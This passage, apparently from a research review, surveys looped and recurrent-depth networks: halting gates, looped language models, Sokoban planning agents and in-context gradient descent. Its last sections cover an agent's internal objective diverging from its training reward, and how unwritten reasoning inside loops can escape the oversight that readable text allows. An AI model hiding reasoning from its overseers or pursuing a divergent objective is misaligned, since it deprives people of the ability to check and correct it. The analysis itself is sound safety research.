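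In a task that required tracing dependencies through a graph, the first version's loop count mostly reflected how many connections a node had, while the second's was more closely related to how far the search had progressed. Deciding when to stop during the computation thus gave the model information that wasn't available at the start.

On a set of 23 standard algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, the models used more loops on larger inputs. But their accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those in training. The models had apparently learned separate solutions for particular sizes. A gate can adjust the loop count to input size even when the network has not learned a general procedure.

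On ordinary language, the link between loops and difficulty disappeared. Moosa and colleagues added their gates to a looped Llama model and tested it on school math problems with zero, one or two extra clauses. For the version that decides after every loop, accuracy fell from 43.7% on the standard problems to 5.1% on the hardest, but the average number of loops per answer token went from 4.11 to 4.00. The gate may not have been stopping too soon, since the model that always ran eight loops got only 5.8% of the hardest problems right, so more loops would hardly have helped. A gate should respond to how much another loop would improve the answer, which can be very little on a problem the model can't solve.

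Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated the choice of when to stop from the quality of the answers at each loop. They trained some models on nested arithmetic with a PonderNet-style gate. They trained others without a gate and gave each loop's answer a fixed weight in the loss, with 30% on the first loop, 21% on the second and so on. After training, they added a simple rule to stop these models when the top answer's score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's.

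The models without gates reached 99% accuracy with an average of about 1.5 loops. With the same preference for early loops, the best models with simple gates needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%. The gates did send harder problems to later loops, but the answers from those loops weren't accurate enough. In one pair of models, running all six loops gave 76.1% accuracy with gate training and 100.0% with constant weights.

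To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze finished models and trained new gates on them. The new gates worked well on models trained with constant weights but gave no improvement on models trained with a gate. The gates could therefore learn a good stopping rule, but training them together with the network had made the intermediate answers worse, perhaps because a loop that the gate rarely selects contributes little to the loss and so improves slowly.

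The same team tested Ouro's released gate against simple stopping rules on six benchmarks and two model sizes. The best simple rule was more accurate in 5 of the 12 comparisons, used fewer loops in 7, and did both in 3. The differences were mostly small, so neither approach was clearly better. Stopping early with Ouro's gate made the smaller model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on the benchmarks they timed.

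### The small puzzle solvers

In 2025, two small looped networks attracted attention by outscoring much larger language models on difficult puzzles. Guan Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules. One updates its state several times, then the other updates once, and the cycle repeats. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which gradually lost Sudoku solutions in Li and colleagues' tests. TRM replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state, and revises the working state several times before each revision of the answer.

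Both models train with repeated supervision:

1. Run the network for a set number of loops and score its answer.
2. Adjust the parameters.
3. Keep the final hidden state, but don't trace later errors back into it.
4. Start again on the same puzzle from that state, for up to 16 rounds.

As with Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss, the network learns to improve the unfinished answer from the previous round. Halting determines when training moves on to another puzzle. HRM estimates the value of stopping and of continuing, with a reward for stopping on a correct answer. TRM uses a simpler output that predicts whether the current answer is correct. Halting saves a lot of training time, but at test time TRM runs all 16 rounds on every puzzle, so its reported scores don't depend on learned stopping.

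The best-known results come from ARC-AGI-1, where each task shows a few pairs of colored grids and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored about 40% on the public evaluation tasks and TRM about 45%. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% for HRM on private tasks, then changed parts of the model to see which mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of the two-module design. Repeated refinement mattered much more. It roughly doubled accuracy compared with a single round, and most of the benefit came from using it in training. Learned halting scored only a few points higher than a fixed number of rounds.

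These scores are now out of date, and they never measured success on wholly unfamiliar tasks. Both models trained on the example pairs from the test tasks, in many rotated, reflected and recolored versions, though not on the answers they had to produce. When the ARC Prize team trained HRM only on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training data. Most of its performance therefore came from learning those particular tasks rather than from skills learned on others.

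## Do large language models gain from looping?

Large language models gain from looping, but how much depends on the comparison. Looped models usually do better than unlooped models with the same number of parameters, especially on math problems. When training compute is equal, an unlooped model with more parameters usually predicts text better, although a large model with two loops has beaten an unlooped model that took equally long to train. Some maze networks kept solving larger mazes when run for more loops, but language models trained on general text rarely improve when they run more loops than in training.

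### Training with a random number of loops

Geiping and colleagues wanted their 3.5-billion-parameter model, Huginn, to work at many different depths, so they drew the number of loops at random during training. The average was about 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. The model had to make a useful prediction wherever it stopped, much as with Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss.

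Long runs use a lot of memory in training. The gradient, which determines how to adjust the shared parameters, is a sum with one term for each time the model uses them:

gradient = g₁ + g₂ + … + gᵣ

Calculating g₁ requires tracing the final error back through all r loops, which means storing every loop's intermediate results. Truncated backpropagation drops the early terms. Geiping and colleagues kept only the last eight. In a run of 40 loops, the first 32 only compute the hidden state, which training treats as a fixed input to the last eight. A run of 100 loops therefore takes no more memory than a run of 40. The opening layers still learn, because their output enters the core again at every loop. However, training doesn't directly reinforce computation in an early loop that improves the result more than eight loops later.

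The table shows the finished model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. SciQ and ARC-Challenge contain science questions (this ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

| Loops | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
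| 8 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Performance on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of facts, leveled off after about eight loops, and performance on the other benchmarks leveled off after about 16. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. It solved none with one loop and 42.1% with 32. A version with averaged parameters reached 47.2% with 64 loops, a number occasionally used in training.

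To see how much of this came from looping, Geiping and colleagues trained an unlooped model with the same number of parameters on 180 billion tokens. It solved 2.2% of the GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved 10.2% after the same number of tokens. But the looped model used far more compute, nearly as much as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues leave a comparison at equal compute to future work.

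### Adding loops to a trained model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several teams have added loops to existing models. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), by McLeish, Li and colleagues, introduced a curriculum for this. Developers turn some of the model's layers into a looped block, then continue training while gradually raising the average number of loops, so the model can adapt to a few loops before it has to handle many.

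Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, used this curriculum on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 16 layers. They looped the middle four layers and left the first seven and last five unlooped. After training on 50 billion more tokens, during which the average number of loops rose to four, the model solved 40.9% of GSM8K problems with one loop and 56.2% with four. An unlooped control, trained further on the same data, solved 44.1%. At four loops, the looped model applies 28 layers per token and the control only 16, so this too is a comparison at equal data rather than equal compute.

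The extra loops rarely changed the model's most likely next token, which was the same after one loop as after four at 95.6% of the positions in its answers. When it did change, the new token had almost always been among the first loop's top five. This looks more like refining a prediction than carrying out a new step of reasoning at each loop. Still, a change at 4.4% of positions means about nine tokens in a 200-token solution, and one changed token can change the rest of the solution.

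Training can also build some of the benefit of extra loops into the parameters. The same team had the model write solutions with four loops and, without checking whether they were right, trained the looped block to reproduce them with one loop. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.5% with one loop and from 56.2% to 62.7% with four. Training on solutions written with one loop raised the four-loop score to 59.3%, so only about half of the four-loop improvement depended on using solutions written with four loops.

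A retrofitted model can also learn a step-by-step procedure if training specifies the steps. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, trained a looped version of Qwen2.5-0.5B to complete one step of a task per loop. It kept doing so after a later stage of training that graded only final answers. Training 6 million added parameters gave an overall accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 84.0% for training the whole 180-million-parameter block. The model stayed at 70% or above on problems of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth covered by step-by-step supervision. Wang and colleagues reached much greater depths with the same language model by also rescaling the hidden state after each loop.

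Looping a finished model without any further training is harder. Its later layers expect the output of one pass through the middle layers, and a second pass pushes the hidden state somewhere they have never seen. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, therefore take smaller steps. If g is the block and K the number of loops, each loop makes only a fraction of the usual change:

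new state = old state + (1/K) × (g(old state) − old state)

Suppose a block normally moves some value from 0 to 4. Running it twice in the ordinary way might take the value to 8. With K = 2, the first loop applies half the change, moving the value to 2. The second loop recalculates the change from the updated value and applies half of it, so the value ends up near 4.

The gains from looping were small and depended heavily on which layers were looped. The largest reported gain was 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In a smaller Qwen3 model, looping four middle layers raised average accuracy on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, while looping all 28 layers lowered it by 27.73 points. These results fit Kapl and colleagues' finding that repeating middle layers rarely helps an ordinary model. Most of the benefit of looping seems to require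 training with loops.

### What a loop is worth

Developers deciding whether to loop a new model need to know how else they could use the same resources. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) held the number of parameters constant. They first had to make training more reliable, because looped language models often fail when their hidden states grow without limit. Part of each update multiplies the old state by a matrix A, like the factor a in x → ax + c. In failed runs, the spectral radius of A had reached 1 or more. Parcae's design keeps it below 1, and the model then trained successfully at learning rates up to five times the highest that worked for the earlier design.

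A 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae model that loops its middle third eight times scored 28.4 on Core, an average over many language tasks. An unlooped model with the same number of parameters and the same data scored 25.5. A 770-million-parameter Parcae model scored 25.1, nearly matching the unlooped model with about 40% fewer parameters, though looping required more computation per token.

Prairie and colleagues also fixed the compute budget, so that more loops meant less training data. With ten times the compute, the best setup used about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. (Compute grows more slowly than the loop count because only a third of the layers loop.) For the 140-million-parameter model, the best loop count was 2 at the smallest budget and 10 at the largest. The unlooped model scored slightly higher on Core at the smallest budget, but the looped model led by 16.2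 to 15.0 at the largest.

Looping is more attractive when a small model has already trained on a lot of data, because there are few other ways to use more compute. But if memory allows, a developer could also make the model larger. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* compares looped models with larger unlooped models that have the same effective depth and training compute. In its formula, r loops of a block are worth r^0.46 separate blocks. The table applies this formula to different loop counts.

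| Loops | Worth in separate blocks | Added by the last loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 0.16 |

Every loop takes as much computation as a separate block, but the second loop is equivalent to only 38% of a separate block and the eighth to 16%. At every compute budget, the looped models predicted text worse than the unlooped one, and the gap grew with the number of loops. The gap persisted in a test with about 20 times the main experiment's largest compute budget.

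The exponent of 0.46 depends on how the model is trained and built. Truncating backpropagation to half of the loops saved about 30% of the training compute per token, so the models could train on more text. They predicted text better as a result, but the exponent fell from 0.45 to 0.38 (both estimates come from the smaller budgets). The improvement came from the additional data, while each loop became less useful. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the hidden state between loops and mix them, raised the exponent to 0.65. With them, two loops matched or beat the unlooped model at some budgets, though the unlooped model did not have hyperconnections.

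These figures measure text prediction, and Saunshi and colleagues had found that looped models reason better than their text-prediction performance suggests. Schwethelm and colleagues looked for this effect but found no consistent differences on math problems or reasoning primitives beyond the variation between runs. Their models may have been too small to show the effect, so it remains unclear whether looping improves reasoning at matched compute.

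### Why recent models loop only twice

Huginn averaged about 32 loops, the Ouro models of Zhu and colleagues use four, and Nanbeige 4.2 and Loopie use two. Neither model size nor the amount of training text grew steadily over this series, but all the later models trained on far more than Huginn's 800 billion tokens, and Nanbeige trained on 28 trillion. In runs of that size, each additional loop adds a lot of computation, and the table above suggests that the second loop helps most. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought only a small gain, slowed training and made it less stable. Each loop also takes up memory when a model generates text, because the model stores attention data for earlier tokens separately for each loop. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing this data between the two loops, but the model got worse.

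This trend is consistent with Prairie and colleagues' finding that the best loop count rises with compute, because their result applies to a model of fixed size. Most developers with a larger budget can also add parameters.

Loopie is the strongest evidence that looping can improve a model without using more compute. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues describe it as a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token. It runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, instead of the usual order of running the whole stack twice. In a smaller model, this order overtook the usual one after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

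One experiment compared Loopie, a looped model, with a larger unlooped model that had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Both were trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. Looped models also did better than unlooped ones at four smaller sizes.

"Equal cost" here means equal training time on the same hardware. The number of operations is roughly proportional to layers × width² × loops. The unlooped model has 48 layers of width 2,048, and Loopie has 27 layers of width 2,304, each used twice:

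(27 × 2,304² × 2) / (48 × 2,048² × 1) ≈ 1.42

Loopie performed about 42% more operations in the same time because its training stored intermediate results for only 27 layers. This freed enough memory for each processor to handle twice as many sequences at once, which used the hardware more efficiently. A developer who pays by the hour benefits from this, but it doesn't show that a loop makes better use of each operation than a separate layer does, so the result is compatible with the exponent of 0.46.

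### More loops than in training

Prairie and colleagues ran their models for up to twice the average number of loops in training. The error in text prediction followed a simple curve:

error after T loops = floor + Z × exp(−z × T/μ)

Here μ is the average number of loops in training, and Z and z are constants fitted to the results. The second term shrinks quickly, and the gains had nearly stopped by the time T reached μ. Developers can lower the floor only by training with more loops or more data, not by running a finished model for longer.

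A looped language model can settle on an answer while its scores for the possible answers keep changing. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how this happens in Huginn and Ouro. Suppose that answers A, B, C and D score 5, 4, 2 and 1 after loop 8, and 8, 6.5, 6 and 3 after loop 32. A stays first, even though it led by only 1 at loop 8 and every score then rose by at least 2. Most of the change was a rise shared by all four answers, which doesn't affect their order. B fell further behind A, and C gained on A but had started too far back to overtake it.

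Luo and Yu measured how early the final answer was safe by these criteria. When they accounted for which answers gained and how far behind those answers were, the earliest safe point came sooner by 22% to 34% of the full run, beyond what the shared rise explained. The calculation uses the final scores, so a model couldn't use it to decide when to stop. It also covers only the usual number of loops, 32 for Huginn and 4 for Ouro.

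Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, tested Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model with more loops than it was trained with. The task was to evaluate small logical circuits, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 64.2% with the four loops used in training and fell slowly to 58.3% with 32.

Ouro normalizes its hidden state after every loop. When the team removed this step from the loops but kept it before the output, accuracy fell to zero within four loops, and the model no longer gave answers of the right kind. The state had not grown much, so runaway growth wasn't the cause. The team concludes that the layers that produce the answer are fitted to the states the loop created during training, so they fail when a change to the loop alters those states.

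That doesn't mean normalization itself helps. The team also trained 32 small models from scratch with four loops each, 16 with normalization between loops and 16 without. The table shows their average accuracy on the circuit task.

| Loops at test time | With normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 (as in training) | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 77.2% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 61.8% | 98.1% |
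| 32 | 58.4% | 93.2% |

The models without normalization kept their answers correct through many more loops. Their hidden states grew almost fivefold, and Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that each new update therefore changed the state by a smaller proportion, which let it settle. They did not measure this directly. Labovich found that outer normalization helped on Sudoku and chess, so its effect probably depends on the task and the rest of the design. These tests measure only whether an answer stays correct when the model runs extra loops. The small models did not generalize to circuits deeper than those in training.

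The same experiments show that comparing looped and unlooped models at the same number of test loops can exaggerate the benefit of looping. The team trained three models that each apply 24 layers: six layers looped four times, twelve looped twice, and 24 used once. With 32 loops at test time, they scored 90.7%, 83.8% and 49.0%, but 32 loops is eight times the training depth for the first model and 32 times for the last. When each ran for eight times its own training depth, the scores were 90.7%, 91.8% and 82.8%, and the differences were within the variation between runs. On a second task, which required following pointers, the looped model still led, but by less.

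### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to an unconfirmed press report, uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to figure out how unfamiliar, game-like environments work. Raschka puts the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. These two scores alone don't show whether the new architecture caused the difference.

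Much of the difference may come from the harness rather than the model. A harness is the software that gives a model its input, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the organization's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. The 99.9% came from OpenAI's own harness, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Changing the harness thus raised the same model's score by 37 percentage points. Raschka doesn't specify the harness behind Sol's 7.8%, so even the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

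Any remaining gap has several possible causes. OpenAI credits Astra's progress to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Raschka, who thinks Astra probably does loop, attributes its success mainly to better training methods and data. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes posts in which ARC Prize describes Astra recording a compact symbolic model of each environment as it plays. Such notes may also contribute to the gap, because they carry results from one step to the next in writing and so can supply serial computation without looping.

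To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to train a second model with the same data, reinforcement learning and compute but no loops, then test both with the same harness. To learn whether loops save memory, compute or both, it would also have to test an unlooped model with the same number of parameters. Without these comparisons, the scores could reflect a large contribution from looping or none.

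## Do recurrent networks learn to search and plan?

Some recurrent networks learn to plan. Recurrent agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban represent several routes for a box, drop those that run into walls, and follow one that remains. But networks without recurrence also learn to look ahead, and a recurrent network can solve a problem step by step without comparing alternatives.

### What would count as search

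A heuristic picks an action directly from features of the current situation, such as "push the box towards the nearest target". A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several candidate plans, assessing where each would lead, and choosing on that basis. A network can therefore have a plan without searching. For example, the maze network that fills in dead ends finds a path without comparing alternatives.

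All of these can produce the same moves, so experimenters have to look inside the network. Evidence of search would have three parts:

1. The activations represent candidate actions before the network takes them.
2. Something in the activations changes when a candidate would turn out badly.
3. Changing the candidates or their assessment changes what the network does.

### The Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on four-box levels using an architecture called DRC. It has three layers of convolutional memory cells, which store a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Before every move, the standard version runs the three layers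 three times, with the board as input each time. It also keeps its hidden state from one move to the next. The agents learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in search procedure.

Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the agents' behavior. After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in simulation of future moves. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. When the team made agents wait up to ten steps before their first move, DRC agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network without the grid structure didn't benefit from waiting.

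This last result suggests that the agent builds up a solution over time. But a complicated set of heuristics could also improve with time, so the behavior alone doesn't establish that the agent plans.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a label from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The main probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. They did far better than probes given the board, so the network had worked out most of the answer, rather than the probe.

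The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the team kept the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the team designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level using the long route. The table compares these patterns with random ones of similar size.

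| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations to send a box in a chosen direction worked 49.3% of the time. It often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, so the plan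 seems to consist mainly of routes for boxes.

This was good evidence of a plan but not of search. The team found no values assigned to candidate plans. The extra time the agent needed on a level was also barely related to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by comparing the values of several plans.

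### How the agent finds a route

A year later, some of the same researchers worked out much of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network doesn't need a probe to decode its plan. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one number per square, and many channels have a simple meaning. In one of them, for example, a high value on a square means that a box will move right from there. The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

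1. It marks possible first moves next to each box and possible last moves next to each target.
2. Learned weights extend each mark to the next square in the same direction or, more weakly, around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase the part that leads nowhere.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

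Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by moving down then right or right then down. Both routes appear in the channels at first, but one is slightly stronger and suppresses the other within about two moves. When the team removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They tested the third step on a level where the growing route turned a corner and hit a wall. Normally, the negative value at the wall spread back to an earlier junction, and the network tried the other branch. When they made the value at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from retreating in 85.1% of cases in the channels for long-term plans and 48.9% in those for short-term plans.

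Together, these experiments meet all three conditions for search. The network represents alternative routes, obstacles weaken its representations of the bad ones, and interfering with this process changes the plan. The earlier study may have missed the network's assessment of routes because it looked for a single value for each whole plan, while the assessment is spread along the route.

This search is still limited. The mechanism finds an open route between a box and a target, but Sokoban is also hard because the boxes must be moved in the right order. The team can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch boxes. They found the same main structures in four other networks trained separately, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

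### Buying time, and larger levels

In the 2024 study, having the agent wait six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Waiting helped because it kept the agent from acting before it had a complete plan. When the agent didn't wait on levels that it could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

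The agent also gives itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Most of the 13,702 cycles that Taufeeque and colleagues collected started within the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere (51% versus 68%), and it improved faster during the cycle. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. Training therefore produced a form of adaptive depth without a halting unit, because the agent can compute for longer by delaying a risky push.

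The last part of the network accepts only 10×10 boards, so to test larger levels, the team replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next move. On a public collection of levels, this version solved 221 of the 486 that fit within the training size and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. It solved simple zig-zag corridors up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 however long it waited.

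The network fails because the values in its channels fade as a route gets longer, and training on small boards never required them to travel far. In the 2025 study, the team multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of another level. With a larger factor, the plan could get stuck in a loop. The network had learned a step that works on larger boards, but it couldn't repeat that step often enough until the team scaled the weights.

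### Looking ahead without loops

Recurrence helps in Sokoban, but planning doesn't require it. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network with no loops and no memory of earlier moves. A probe predicted its future box moves about as well as the recurrent agent's. The plan formed over the first four of the network's nine blocks, so separate layers did what successive loops do in the recurrent agent. The ordinary network solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels after two billion training steps, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent one. The ordinary network also can't improve a plan by waiting, because it starts from scratch at every move.

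Even in DRC agents, repeating layers before each move isn't essential. Guez and colleagues trained a version with nine separate layers that ran once per move. It learned more slowly than the version with three layers run three times, but it eventually reached 94% on medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5%. The nine-layer version still carried its hidden state from one move to the next, so the comparison tests only repetition within a move.

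*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer without loops, the neural network in the strong chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine combines this network with an explicit tree search, but the paper studies the network by itself, which suggests a move after a single forward pass. The network treats each square as a token, so researchers can see where it stores information about a future move.

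The test positions each had one clearly best line of play that was hard to find without looking ahead. Activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move, and some attention heads passed information between the squares of earlier and later moves. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, although this varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke the network's computation into smaller parts and found that the network works on several tactical ideas in parallel.

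A network can look ahead without using the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Leela's training may also favor look-ahead more than most training does, because the network learns to predict which moves the engine's tree search will prefer, whereas the Sokoban agents had no such search to imitate.

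### Looped transformers that learn to fit data

Some looped transformers learn an iterative procedure that involves no search. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave a network input-output pairs generated by a hidden rule, then had it predict the output for a new input. The rule changed with every prompt, so the network had to learn it from the examples without updating its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

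If the rule is linear, gradient descent can find it by improving a guess repeatedly. Suppose the hidden rule is y = 3x and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6). The guess w starts at 0, and each step applies

new w = w + 0.2 × average of x × (y − w × x)

This gives 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, approaching 3. Each step uses the same formula and needs the examples again, so a looped network with recall is well suited to this.

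Yang and colleagues trained a single layer with up to 20 loops on linear rules with 20 input variables, scoring its answers over the last 15 loops. The looped layer matched a transformer with 12 separate layers while using a twelfth of the parameters, and its answers stayed stable when it ran for more loops than in training. Without recall, its answers quickly got worse.

A looped network can, in principle, do something different in each loop, like a stack of separate layers. For tasks that require following links, *Inside the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether the network advances by a fixed number of links per loop, as an iterative algorithm should. Yang and colleagues had looked for similar evidence of iteration in regression. In their looped network, the best-fitting rule became steadily easier to read from the hidden state with each loop, whereas in the ordinary transformer it was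 easiest to read at about the tenth layer.

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved that a simplified version of this network can learn gradient descent through training. Its attention has no softmax, most of its weights are fixed at zero, and its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. With L loops and enough examples in each prompt, the parameters with the lowest error make the network carry out exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, which can use a different step size in each direction. Under further assumptions, a continuous version of training gets close to these parameters.

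With ten input variables and two loops, the proof requires more than 650 million examples per prompt. In experiments, though, the network learned nearly the predicted parameters from small numbers of examples. Networks trained with two or five loops also kept improving when run for more loops, even on inputs from a different distribution.

New inputs can differ only so much from the training inputs, because training fixes the step size. In the example above, multiplying every x and y by 3 moves the guess from 0 to 13.5 and then to −33.75. Gatmiry and colleagues' guarantee covers new inputs only if their covariance, which measures how widely they spread, is less than twice that of the training inputs in every direction. Tripling the inputs multiplies their covariance by nine. Yang and colleagues found that their looped network did worse than the ordinary one on tripled inputs, perhaps for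 a similar reason. They concluded that it had learned a procedure for its training distribution rather than an algorithm that works on any input.

Even a perfect version of the regression model would solve only one kind of problem. It could fit a new linear rule in every prompt, which is more flexible than memorizing rules, but if run for longer it would only fit the same kind of rule more precisely. It also keeps a single guess and corrects it, so it never chooses between alternatives. The Sokoban agent does compare alternatives, but its weights encode how boxes move on a grid and would not help with regression. Neither result shows that loops produce a general ability to reason.

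### What the networks are optimizing

The proof shows that the simplified regression network's internal objective is to reduce the squared error on the examples in its prompt. This objective is closely related to the training objective, and the network takes no actions to pursue it.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that the Sokoban agent is a learned optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. They also argue that this objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, so longer routes earn less, but the values in the path channels don't depend on route length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because routes grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first and suppress the other.

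To check this, the team set the agent's hidden state by hand on a level with routes of 13 and 7 moves. When they filled in most of both routes, leaving a gap of two squares in each, the agent chose the longer route. When they left a gap of three squares in the longer route and two in the shorter one, it chose the shorter route. The agent's choice depended on how soon a route connected rather than on its length.

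The experiment used one level with an artificial starting state. The agent's real objective may be to find a connected route quickly, or the agent may have the intended objective and pursue it with an imperfect method. The experiment fits both explanations, which usually predict the same moves in ordinary play.

The tests outside the training conditions don't settle the question either. Larger boards and extra boxes test whether the agent can still solve a puzzle, but the goal is still to put boxes on targets. To test which objective the agent learned, researchers would need a situation in which two goals that coincided in training require different actions. For example, they could train an agent on levels where every target is next to a wall, then move the targets into the open and see whether the agent pushes boxes to the targets or to the walls. None of the Sokoban studies did this. The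 regression experiments changed the distribution of the inputs but kept the same measure of error, and the chess studies examined how the network finds good moves, not what it would pursue if its learned objective and winning required different moves.

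## How much unwritten reasoning does looping allow, and can it be read?

The Sokoban agents never write down their plans, and researchers needed several years to find the plans in the activations. A language model that reasons in text is easier to oversee because a person or another model can read what it writes. How much looping weakens this oversight depends on how much unwritten reasoning it allows and whether anyone can read the hidden states.

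### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much unwritten reasoning a model could do by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of serial computation between points that people can read. They treat the model as a circuit and look for the longest path that avoids readable values, which are normally the input and output tokens. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums.

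Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four numbers each, and one output. It uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. For the first hidden layer, the circuit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
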